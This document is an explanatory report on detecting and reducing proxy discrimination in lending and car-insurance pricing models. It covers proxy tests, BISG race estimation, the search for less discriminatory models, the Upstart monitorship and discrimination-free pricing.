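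The Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 people's records from the 1994 US census, shows how an average can hide such a pocket. Its "relationship" variable records how each person is related to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are men, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are women. Weerts measured the link between relationship and sex using mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The result was only 0.271, because other common values, such as "not in family", are weak predictors of a person's sex. A lender that put variables above 0.5 on its red list would have left this one off.

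Averages can also rank a weaker proxy above a stronger one. In the same data, 95% of people born in the Philippines are in the Asian-Pacific Islander category, compared with 3% of everyone. Yet Sharma found that being born in the United States had higher mutual information with that category (0.035) than being born in the Philippines (0.019). US birth scores higher because the dataset has nearly 44,000 people born in the US and only 295 born in the Philippines.

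Combinations of variables that act as a proxy are harder to find than pockets. Weerts imagines a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Once enough women have graduated, neither attendance at the school nor age is a good predictor of sex on its own. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. A reviewer who examined the two variables separately would probably approve both.

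Yeom and colleagues found a large combination of this kind in data on 1,994 American communities. They trained a linear model to predict violent crime from 90 census and police variables, after removing those that measured race directly. They defined the protected attribute as the difference between the Black and white percentages of each community's population. The single input most closely tied to it had an association of 0.73. A component combining 58 inputs had an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one variable made little difference, because others carried nearly the same information.

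To look for combinations of inputs that act as proxies, Weerts suggests training a model to predict the protected attribute from a set of inputs. The model should be the same type as the one the lender will deploy, since a linear model could miss a pattern that a decision tree would find. With enough variables, groups and subgroups to test, some combinations will look like proxies by chance.

### Testing for the most revealing value

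Sharma's test, published in November 2026, covers pockets but not combinations. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Sharma discloses this and says that the paper takes a lender's perspective rather than an applicant's and does not describe how Upstart or its partners screen variables.

The tester divides an input's values into regions. For a category such as country of birth, each country is a region. For a number such as income, the tester might split applicants into ten equal bands. The tester then finds the region where the group makes up the largest share of people and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold *T*.

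A fixed threshold would protect small groups the least. Suppose the tester flagged any region where the group made up at least 95% of applicants. If the group is half of all applicants, the region's values would have to be at least 19 times as common among members as among non-members for the region to be flagged. The minimum would be 614 times if the group is 3% of applicants, and 4.75 times if it is 80%.

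Sharma instead fixes this multiple, known in statistics as a Bayes factor, and calculates the threshold from it. Write π for the group's share of all applicants and *B* for the required Bayes factor. Then:

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

With *B* = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half of applicants and about 0.37 for a group that makes up 3%. The test can therefore flag a value even when most people who have it are outside the group. In the Adult data, only 20% of people born in the Dominican Republic are in the "other" race category, but the test flags that birthplace because the category makes up just 0.8% of people in the dataset.

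A small region can reach the threshold by chance, especially when the tester picks the region with the highest share out of many. Sharma therefore recommends comparing *T* with a cautious lower estimate of the group's share. In the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" for men, "wife" for women, and nine countries of birth, including China, India and Vietnam, for Asian-Pacific Islanders. It also flagged work in private households, where 94% of the 242 workers were women, although the mutual information between that occupation and sex was only 0.004.

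Sharma also ran simulations with known answers. Each had 10,000 records, with 20% of people in the group, and three of the inputs had equally revealing regions. The group's share rose steadily along the scale in one input, jumped in a single band near the middle in another, and was high only for a rare value that 1% of people had in the third. At a true Bayes factor of 40, the inputs' correlations with group membership were 0.62, 0.02 and 0.18. The test's estimates of the highest share were much closer together, at 0.89, 0.86 and 0.85, and all exceeded the threshold of 0.83. When the true factor was exactly 19, the estimates averaged 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, so the test would tend to miss an input exactly at the threshold.

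The width of the regions also affects what the test can detect. Suppose 1% of applicants have incomes in a particular range and all of them belong to the group. In a test with ten bands, they would share a band with nine times as many other people. If the group makes up 20% of those others, its share of the band would be 28%, far below 83%. Narrower bands would find the pocket but also produce more false alarms.

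Lenders usually have only estimates of group membership, which creates a further problem. Suppose the estimates give every true member a 90% chance of belonging to the group and every non-member a 10% chance. A region where members make up 95% of people will then appear to contain only 86%. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold by the same amount, which works if the estimates are equally accurate across all values of the input. They are not when the input is zip code and the estimates are themselves based on where people live, so the correction fails for one of the inputs that lenders have most reason to suspect.

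The lender also chooses *B*. Sharma suggests sorting inputs into low, medium and high risk with two values of *B*, guided by the Bayes factors of inputs that practitioners already accept, such as credit scores. This would make a lender's decisions more consistent but would also build the industry's existing tolerance into the standard.

### A rule that passes with a large disparity

The test would not flag the postcode lender. Outside postcode X, group B makes up 53% of applicants, compared with 40% overall, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.67. The share would have to reach 93% to meet the threshold of *B* = 19. Inside X, the factor for group A is 1.4. Both factors are far below the threshold, although the rule's adverse impact ratio is 0.71.

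A stricter value of *B* would not solve this. When a lender decides on a single yes-or-no input, the Bayes factor for the refused applicants is one group's refusal rate divided by the other's, here 50% over 30%. If a lender refused 90% of group B and 5% of group A, the factor would be 18, and the input would pass at *B* = 19 with an adverse impact ratio of 0.11. Even at *B* = 3, a rule that refused 75% of group B and 26% of group A would pass, with a ratio of 0.34.

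The test can still find inputs that nearly identify a person's protected group, which is the concern behind disparate treatment. But a lender would be badly wrong to treat a clean result as evidence of equal outcomes, and Sharma accepts that lenders need to test for disparate impact separately.

### Removing an input or adjusting it

Lenders usually remove a proxy once they find it. Removal is easy to carry out and easy for a regulator to verify, but it discards any information the input carries about repayment and may do little to prevent proxy discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz argue that when a protected trait is itself predictive, and no other data capture its effect more directly, a model without the obvious proxies will rely on less obvious ones.

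Sometimes a small edit to a variable is enough to stop it from acting as a proxy. Datta and colleagues note that the ideal repair for the relationship variable would be to remove gender from it. A lender could do this by merging "husband" and "wife" into "spouse". In the Adult data, 89% of spouses would still be men, compared with 67% of everyone, but the Bayes factor would fall from thousands to about 4. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which may reveal that an applicant is old. A lender could trim the longest histories so that the variable no longer identifies older people but still separates new borrowers from established ones.

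Sharma's feature adjuster automates such edits. It adds a correction to the input, which it calculates from the applicant's other inputs:

adjusted input = original input + *g*(other inputs)

During training, a program searches for a function *g* that lowers the group's share in the most revealing region, with a penalty for large corrections. Training requires data on group membership, but the lender doesn't need that data to score applicants later.

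Sharma tried this test on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race alone", which made up 11.7% of people but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. It did so only because Sharma had set *B* at 3. With *B* at 19, the category would have had to make up 72% of those without a diploma.

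The table compares several versions of the education variable. Accuracy is measured as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. A neural network produced the adjusted versions, each with a smaller penalty for large corrections than the one before.

| Version of the education variable | Highest group share | Bayes factor | Gain in AUC over removal |
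|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 3.2 | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 0.256 | 2.6 | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted lightly | 0.240 | 2.4 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted more | 0.161 | 1.5 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted most | 0.140 | 1.2 | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 1.0 | 0 |

The middle adjustment halves the Bayes factor and keeps 77% of the accuracy that removal would lose. Random noise does much worse. In simulations with a strongly predictive input, the adjusted versions of the flagged proxies kept between 68% and 90% of the gain, and all passed the test.

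These results are less impressive than they look, because the adjustment is reversible in principle. The correction depends only on the other inputs, which the model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value. The adjuster therefore stops the input from revealing the group on its own, but the inputs together still reveal as much as before. A model cannot undo random noise this way, which helps to explain why noise reduces accuracy so much more. Sharma acknowledges that the method addresses only single inputs.

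The experiments also do not show whether adjustment helps the group it is meant to protect, since they measure proxy capacity and accuracy but not how decisions change for each group. Sharma notes that it is not settled whether the law allows a developer to use protected attributes during training in this way. Two applicants with the same education could also receive different adjusted values, which a lender might struggle to explain to them.

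Removing an input is better when it adds little accuracy, and a simple edit is better when only one or two of its values cause the problem. An automated adjustment is easiest to justify when the input is valuable and no simple edit would fix the problem. Even then, the lender would need to check what the whole model can infer and how its decisions differ between groups.

### Limiting the proxy power of the whole model

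*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes a legal test that compares whole models instead of single inputs. If two models predict repayment equally well, the lender should use the one with less total proxy power. A lender should therefore remove any proxy if doing so doesn't make the model less accurate.

Fagan imagines a bank that predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint accounts. Both inputs predict default only because divorced people default more often, so they lose all predictive power when a statistician adds marital status to the model. If the bank could predict default just as well from something unrelated to marital status, such as military service, it should switch. Fagan concedes that such a replacement is unlikely, because anything that predicted default that well in this example would probably correlate with marital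 status too.

The choice is harder when a model with less proxy power is also slightly less accurate. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap permissible proxy power and refine the caps as courts and developers learn more. A small loss of accuracy may only reflect differences in measurement, and administering a cap would be cheaper than disputing every fraction of a percentage point.

A cap on the whole model would cover combinations of variables, which lists of individual variables miss, and would let lenders choose which inputs to drop. But it would still limit only what the inputs reveal about group membership. In the postcode example, postcode explains about 4% of the variation in group membership (a correlation of 0.20), so a cap of 5% would leave the 20-point gap in approvals unchanged. A cap low enough to exclude postcode would probably also exclude many useful variables.

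## Measuring outcomes and searching for fairer credit models

A lender that screens its inputs carefully could still end up with the postcode rule and its 20-point gap, so it also has to check whom the finished model approves. Staff first rate how much harm the model could do, which determines how thoroughly they test it. They then estimate applicants' race, compute the disparities between groups and, if they are large, search for a less discriminatory alternative. Finally, someone decides which model to use.

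In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) describe how American lenders carry out these steps. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. Everyone who worked at a lender subject to fair lending law described a team dedicated to fair lending. Models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set interest rates, get the full set of tests, while others may get a lighter review. The study included no one from smaller lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work generously.

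### Estimating race from surname and address

American mortgage lenders collect data on applicants' race, but most other lenders don't and instead rely on estimates, usually from a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and updates it based on where the applicant lives, using census figures for both.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.3% of all members of B and 0.1% of all members of A. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the share of that group living in the area gives:

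B: 0.40 × 0.003 = 0.0012

A: 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006

The two results add up to 0.0018, and B accounts for 0.0012 of that, or 67%. The address raised the estimate from 40% because a member of B is three times as likely as a member of A to live in the area. In general:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The multiplication is valid only if surname and address are unrelated within each group. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The census puts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent in one "Asian" category, but an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern US. Another problem, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), is that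 the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many minority surnames because they are rare.

BISG became standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explained how its staff used it. The bureau's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) reports that BISG is more accurate than surname or address alone. A study commissioned by a lenders' trade association found that BISG had significant bias and high error rates, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*. Both findings could be right, since BISG could be more accurate than the alternatives and still make many errors.

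Asking applicants their race or ethnicity would be more accurate than estimating it from their surname and address with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB says lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not collect demographic data. Black and colleagues say lenders have an option to collect it, but that regulators' acceptance of BISG has given lenders a reason not to.

### How the estimates distort measured disparities

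An auditor can use the probabilities to assign a person to a group when the probability exceeds a cutoff such as 80% (thresholding), or to split each person between groups (weighting). Under weighting, an applicant with a 67% probability of belonging to B counts as 0.67 of a member of B and 0.33 of a member of A.

Weighting sounds more careful, but it can hide most of a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and its 600 applicants have only two combinations of surname and area:

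| | Members of B | Members of A | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combination (67% B) | 100 of 200 approved | 70 of 100 approved | 170 of 300 approved |
| Second combination (33% B) | 50 of 100 approved | 140 of 200 approved | 190 of 300 approved |

The auditor sees only the last column and the probabilities. Weighting the approvals by those probabilities gives B two-thirds of the 170 and one-third of the 190, about 177 of 300, or 58.9%. A gets the remaining 183, or 61.1%. The measured gap is 2.2 percentage points instead of 20, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.96 instead of 0.71.

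The gap shrinks because everyone in a row has the same weights, so weighting cannot detect unequal treatment of people with the same surname and area. McCartan and colleagues restate an earlier result that gives the size of the error in a large sample:

estimated approval rate − true approval rate = −(average covariance of approval and membership within each surname and area) / (the group's share of applicants)

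For B, the covariance is −0.044 and the share is 0.5, so the estimate is 8.9 points too high. More certain probabilities would reduce the error. If the two rows were 95% and 5% B, the measured gap would be 16 points.

McCartan and colleagues show that weighting understates the gap between two groups whenever one group does worse within every combination of surname and area. Thresholding can overstate or understate the gap, which *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) attributes to how outcomes vary between and within areas. The people whom thresholding assigns to B mostly live where B is concentrated. If lenders approve few applicants of any group in those areas, thresholding can exaggerate B's disadvantage.

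The errors can be large. McCartan and colleagues tested weighting on North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimate was 24.1. Their correction brought it to 48.5. The correction compares people in the same area who have different surnames, and assumes that a surname doesn't affect the outcome once race and area are known. That assumption would fail for a lender that treated applicants differently because of their names.

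Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) studied small-business lending in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, first using records from a pandemic loan programme in which borrowers had stated their race. In classifying borrowers as Black or not, BISG made more than two errors for every Black borrower it correctly identified. Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely a legacy of slavery, so surnames are a weaker indicator of race for Black people than for Hispanic or Asian people. Predictions from a classifier that used borrowers' LinkedIn photographs had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported race, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

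The researchers then applied both methods to about 12,000 applicants on Lendio, an online loan marketplace. The approval gap between non-Black and Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points using photographs but 1.3 using BISG, which understated the gap by 43%. They suggest that lenders may respond to BISG-based supervision by favouring non-Black applicants whose names and addresses make them look Black to the regulator. The smaller gap is weak evidence of this, because the way BISG is calculated can shrink a gap even when no lender is trying to exploit it.

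BISG also tends to miss Black borrowers who live in richer, whiter areas. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that if regulators used actual race, lending to Black borrowers would rise but would also shift towards those areas.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) proposes a replacement for weighting that should not systematically understate or overstate disparities in large samples. *Imputing Race* compares several ways of estimating race and warns that the choice can change a study's conclusions. At a minimum, a lender should be wary of a ratio just above its threshold.

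### What lenders test and how they search

Lenders test approvals with the adverse impact ratio, and scores or interest rates with the standardised mean difference. Other checks vary between lenders. At one institution in the interview study, staff compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and rated the model low risk if it didn't widen the historical gap. This is closer to a calibration check than a test of impact. A well-calibrated model would pass even if it approved very few members of a group, so nobody would look for a fairer alternative.

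One engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. A lawyer's firm often ran no statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate but choose different people, so a search may find a fairer one. A rejected applicant who sues rarely has the data to do this search. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to do it.

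Most of the interviewees who described a search for fairer models used "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, records its accuracy and disparities, and repeats this for every input. With 100 inputs, this produces 100 alternatives, although more than 10³⁰ combinations of those inputs are possible. The method also works poorly when inputs carry overlapping information. Several interviewees thought drop-one no longer worked for complex models.

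A few lenders search much more widely by training thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. They then choose the one with the smallest disparities among those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. This takes a lot of computation, but it can work even when no single input causes the disparity.

Lenders often bar modellers from seeing demographic data, to keep race out of the model, but this makes it harder to search for fairer models. At some firms, modellers cannot see the results of the disparity tests either. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model without knowing how. Some lenders have started to let modellers use a tool that reports disparities without revealing anyone's race. One firm limits how often they can run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions of a model might work out the demographic information indirectly.

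### Who decides, and why lenders test

The fair lending team usually only advises. Black and colleagues found that business units decide whether to adopt a fairer alternative model and how much accuracy they will give up for it, nearly always case by case. One interviewee called the arguments over this trade-off "the source of half of my misery in life". Some modellers rejected any loss of accuracy. They would turn down a model that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers if the existing model scored 0.50.

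Lenders do this work mainly because regulators examine them. Federal examiners can inspect a lender's testing without waiting for a complaint, whereas American employment regulators mostly respond to complaints. One lawyer said the firm searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than because it feared a lawsuit.

Examinations can also encourage lenders to do the minimum. A lender whose model shows a disparity often prepares a memo for the regulator that lists the tests, any alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. An engineer saw a large difference between showing a regulator that a firm was trying and wanting to find a better model.

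This pressure has weakened since the interviews. The CFPB stopped pursuing bias assessments based solely on statistics, and its 2026 lending rule removed disparate impact from the regulation that lenders follow. If examinations matter as much as the interviewees said, many lenders will probably search less for fairer models.

### The Upstart monitorship

The public can rarely see one of these searches in detail. Upstart, the lending marketplace where Sharma works, is an exception. Its model used information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders using such data charged applicants who had attended minority-serving institutions more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm,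 test its model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of four public reports on the monitorship.

Upstart changed the model before testing began. It stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that the average for colleges where one minority group made up at least 80% of students equaled the average for the rest. The monitor tested only the revised model, so the reports cannot show whether the original treated these applicants worse.

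The monitor estimated race using weighted BISG probabilities and sex using first names. An adverse impact ratio below 0.90 or a standardised mean difference in interest rates above 0.30 triggered a search for alternative models. Relman Colfax chose a stricter threshold than four-fifths because a lender can change an automated model and measure the effect more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

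The monitor also decided against comparing only applicants with similar credit histories, because that would treat the usual credit criteria as fixed. The search was meant to find out whether other criteria would work as well with less disparity.

The tests did not find sufficient evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but they couldn't rule out that combinations of inputs were. The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and again a year later. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. No group's gap in interest rates exceeded 0.30. The public reports leave out the exact ratios. Because weighting tends to shrink gaps, the disparity for Black applicants may have been larger than the monitor measured.

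Upstart told National Mortgage News that the racial disparities in approvals were an industry-wide problem driven by decades of racial inequity (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

The monitor then trained many versions of the model with different combinations of inputs and settings. It would reject any version that created a large new disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk much less accurately for some groups. Relman Colfax (2022) focused on two alternatives:

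| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned fees from the additional loans, while its partners bore most of the risk. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which biases the comparison in that model's favour. They also leave out applicants it wrongly rejected.

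The prediction error combines the risks of default and early repayment. Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, so its additional error seems to have come mostly from predicting early repayment. Its accuracy on default also eases the concern that Model 2 would help Black applicants by giving them loans they couldn't repay. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer reliable borrowers.

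### How much accuracy a lender should give up

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax instead asked Upstart to use the same method for future versions. Upstart accepted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the monitor's standard for deciding whether an alternative model was accurate enough.

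Upstart and the monitor both measured accuracy by training a model on most of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different portions held out. The monitor calculated a 68% probability that chance would shift the existing model's average error by no more than about 10 points in either direction. It treated any alternative model within that range as accurate enough, because Upstart had already accepted the same uncertainty in its own model.

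Upstart compared the two models on the same portions of data and tested whether one was consistently better. The two methods can give different results. Suppose the existing model's errors on five portions are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 points, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The monitor's range would be about 7 points either side of 1,000, so the alternative would pass with its average of 1,005. It would fail Upstart's test because its error was higher on every portion.

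Upstart's test is better for finding out which model is more accurate, because it tests both models on the same easy and hard cases. But it doesn't show whether the difference in accuracy matters to the business. The monitor's range isn't a very good measure of that either, because it depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 portions instead of five would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5. Model 2 would still have passed, but only narrowly, even though its errors would cost the same.

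The monitor had some evidence that small differences fade. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it beat the baseline on two of five portions. But the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to drop, which may have helped the alternative.

Some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by 5%, so they can't easily argue that a smaller drop is unacceptable when it would reduce a disparity. This reasoning applies less to Upstart, which typically updates its model for an average gain of as little as 1 point. Upstart also said that its lenders and investors were highly sensitive to accuracy.

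The law doesn't settle how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce disparity. Under the official commentary on the federal lending regulation, as the monitor quoted it in 2022, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" with less disparity. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, and they disagree about whether that means identical. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

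A rule against any loss of accuracy would make most searches fail, because developers have usually tuned the existing model to maximize the chosen measure. Relman Colfax warned that testing under such a rule could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this. A limit on lost profit would probably be easier to defend than either statistical test. The parties would at least have to argue about whether a 3.6% loss was acceptable and how much of it was real.

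Upstart still rejected the standard when the monitorship ended in March 2024. It had also proposed a special programme, targeted by neighbourhood, to offer lower rates to disadvantaged groups, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

### Using race to build a fairer model

Searching for a less discriminatory alternative requires some information about race, even if only an estimate. A lender generally may not use race to score applicants, but people disagree about whether it may use race earlier, when building or choosing the model.

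The more cautious approach is to train many models without race and use demographic data only to choose among them. Several engineers in the interview study said their firms were comfortable with this. Other methods use race during training. In adversarial debiasing, a second model detects disparities in the first model's predictions, and the first is trained to reduce them while staying accurate. One engineer found a method of this kind far more effective than drop-one. Upstart says it has deployed adversarial debiasing but, citing operational costs, plans to use it to reduce approval disparities only when the adverse impact ratio is below 0.80. The monitor recommended using it, if it works, whenever the ratio is below 0.90.

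Many lenders avoid these methods for fear of committing disparate treatment. They worry that changing a model to help one racial group means making a decision because of race, and that some applicants from other groups may lose loans as a result. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can use demographics directly in building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Regulators had encouraged lenders to reduce bias but hadn't fully approved the methods.

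Black and colleagues argue that using demographic data in development is not necessarily disparate treatment, because the finished model can give two applicants with the same data the same score, whatever their race. Under disparate impact law, it also matters whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and finding out requires comparing how models affect different groups.

The disagreement is partly about whether disparate treatment concerns only how a model treats each applicant or also why the lender chose it. If two models are equally accurate and the lender picks the one with the smaller gap, it is hard to say that any applicant had a better claim under the other model. If the fairer model is less accurate, a rejected applicant can argue that the lender would have approved them but for its concern about race. The legal risk therefore probably grows as the lender gives up more accuracy.

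## Car insurance prices in Illinois and Colorado's unfinished testing rule

An insurer's model sets a price rather than approving or denying an application as a lender's model does, so a proxy can raise the price by a little or a lot. Testers therefore have to separate how much an input predicts claims on its own from how much it predicts them by revealing a customer's group. The calculation is simple if they know each customer's group and expected claims.

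### How a proxy gets into a price

Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers in groups A and B. Their expected claims per year depend on both group and region:

| | Group A | Group B | Share of customers in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $300 | $400 | 80% |
| South | $200 | $300 | 20% |

Living in the North adds $100 to a customer's expected claims, and belonging to B adds another $100. If the law forbids the insurer to use group membership, it will probably charge everyone in a region the average cost there:

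North: 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 400 = $380

South: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 300 = $220

Northerners pay $160 more, although living in the North adds only $100 to their claims. They pay the other $60 because the share of customers in B is 60 percentage points higher in the North, and each member of B costs $100 more. The extra charge also hurts members of A in the North, who each pay $80 more than their expected cost because most of their neighbours belong to B.

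The coefficient-shift test measures this effect. It follows Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, who illustrated their approach with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. The tester fits two regressions, the second of which adds group membership:

cost = μ + φ × North

cost = μ′ + φ′ × North + κ × B

In this example, φ is 160, φ′ is 100 and κ is 100. The coefficient on location falls by 60, or 37.5% of its original size, and that drop is the part of the location charge that reflects group membership. According to Huang and Hooker, the Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to examine whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race.

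Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, give a formula that removes the effect. Write *x* for the inputs the insurer may use and *d* for the group, and add up over the groups:

group-blind price = Σ expected cost(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x*)

discrimination-free price = Σ expected cost(*x*, *d*) × P(*d*)

The group-blind price weights the groups by their shares among people with the same inputs, here people in the same region. The discrimination-free price weights them by their shares among all customers, so region cannot serve as a proxy for group. If the groups make up equal shares of all customers, the North pays $350 and the South $250, and the $100 difference is due to location. Lindholm and colleagues describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same.

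| Pricing method | North | South | Average paid by A | Average paid by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By region and group | $300 or $400 | $200 or $300 | $220 | $380 |
| Group-blind | $380 | $220 | $252 | $348 |
| Discrimination-free | $350 | $250 | $270 | $330 |

Members of B still pay $60 more on average under the discrimination-free price, because 80% of them live in the North. The formula removes the proxy effect but doesn't equalise outcomes. Anyone who thinks location is an illegitimate factor, perhaps because past segregation decided who lives where, will not accept the remaining gap. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) also gives an example in which a discrimination-free price fails all three of the most popular criteria for fairness between groups.

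The price also has practical problems. The insurer needs to know its customers' groups to calculate the price, even though it doesn't use a customer's group when quoting. A member of B in the North costs the insurer $400 but pays $350, so other customers subsidise them. Total premiums may also fall short of claims. In Lindholm and colleagues' invented health insurance example, women claim more than men and make up 85% of smokers. A gender-blind insurer would expect 0.229 claims per smoker, and the formula lowers this to 0.200. Across all customers, the formula predicts 110.77 claims, but they made 112. The insurer can close the gap by giving women a weight of 48.3% in the formula instead of 44.8%, their actual share.

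The adjustment can also increase an input's effect on the price. If women in that example smoked less than men, their higher claims would partly hide the cost of smoking in a gender-blind price, and the formula would raise smokers' prices relative to everyone else's. Sometimes the formula cannot produce a price. An insurer that uses education as an input has no data on men who attended a girls' college, so it would have to drop the input or assume what such a man would cost.

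### Quotes from 34 insurers

Outsiders rarely have data on individual claims, so they test prices instead. Huang and Hooker used quotes that the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports had collected for a 2017 investigation. The data contain 31,382 quotes, one from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 Illinois zip codes. All are for liability cover for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry.

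In 104 of the zip codes, at least half of the residents are not white. The average quote there was $482, which was 35.5% more than the $356 average elsewhere. Insurers' average claims cost per insured vehicle was only 11.6% higher there.

To test for conditional demographic parity, the researchers fitted a regression for each insurer:

log(premium) = μ + β × minority + γ × log(risk) + ψ × Chicago + *r*

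"Minority" marks the 104 zip codes, "risk" is the state's figure for average claims cost, and *r* is what the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β gives the price gap between minority and white zip codes of similar risk, after allowing for a difference between Chicago and the rest of the state. A β of 0.10 means that premiums are about 10.5% higher in minority zip codes.

The tester then needs a standard error, which indicates how much β might change with a different sample. The usual formula treats *r* as random noise with the same spread for every observation. But an insurer's pricing algorithm has no noise, since the same driver at the same address gets the same quote every time. Here *r* consists of the parts of the pricing formula that the regression leaves out, such as territory charges, and these can be much larger in some kinds of zip code than in others. The usual formula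 can therefore be wrong in either direction. In symbols, the usual and corrected formulas are:

usual variance = σ̂² (XᵀX)⁻¹

corrected variance = (XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ *r*ᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

X is the table of regression inputs, *x*ᵢ is the row for observation *i*, and σ̂² is the average squared residual. The corrected version uses each observation's own squared residual instead, which accounts for the regression fitting some places worse than others. Statisticians have long used this "sandwich" formula when the spread of the noise is uneven. Huang and Hooker show that an audit of a fixed algorithm needs it for another reason, and they use a variant that also enlarges the residuals of unusual observations.

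In the Illinois data, the corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones, and for 14 insurers the difference was more than 15%. The correction didn't change any insurer's result, because all the price gaps were large enough to be significant under either formula.

### Making the insurer show that the gap is small

Under a significance test, an insurer can pass because it has too little data. Huang and Hooker prefer equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation that assumes the gap is unacceptably large unless the insurer provides evidence that it isn't.

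The tester first sets a tolerance and then calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the gap. There are three possible verdicts:

- Pass, if the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- Fail, if the whole interval is outside it.
- Insufficient information, if the interval crosses the boundary. The tester should then collect more data.

More data helps a fair insurer under this system because it narrows the interval. Suppose a pilot of 1,000 quotes measures the gap with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the tolerance is 5% and the true gap is 2%. The insurer would need about 6,200 quotes for an 80% chance of passing, according to the paper's sample-size formula.

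Huang and Hooker set two tolerances, and an insurer has to meet both to pass. The first, taken from Colorado's draft insurance rule, is 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The second, based on the four-fifths rule of thumb, requires the ratio of premiums to stay between 0.80 and 1.25.

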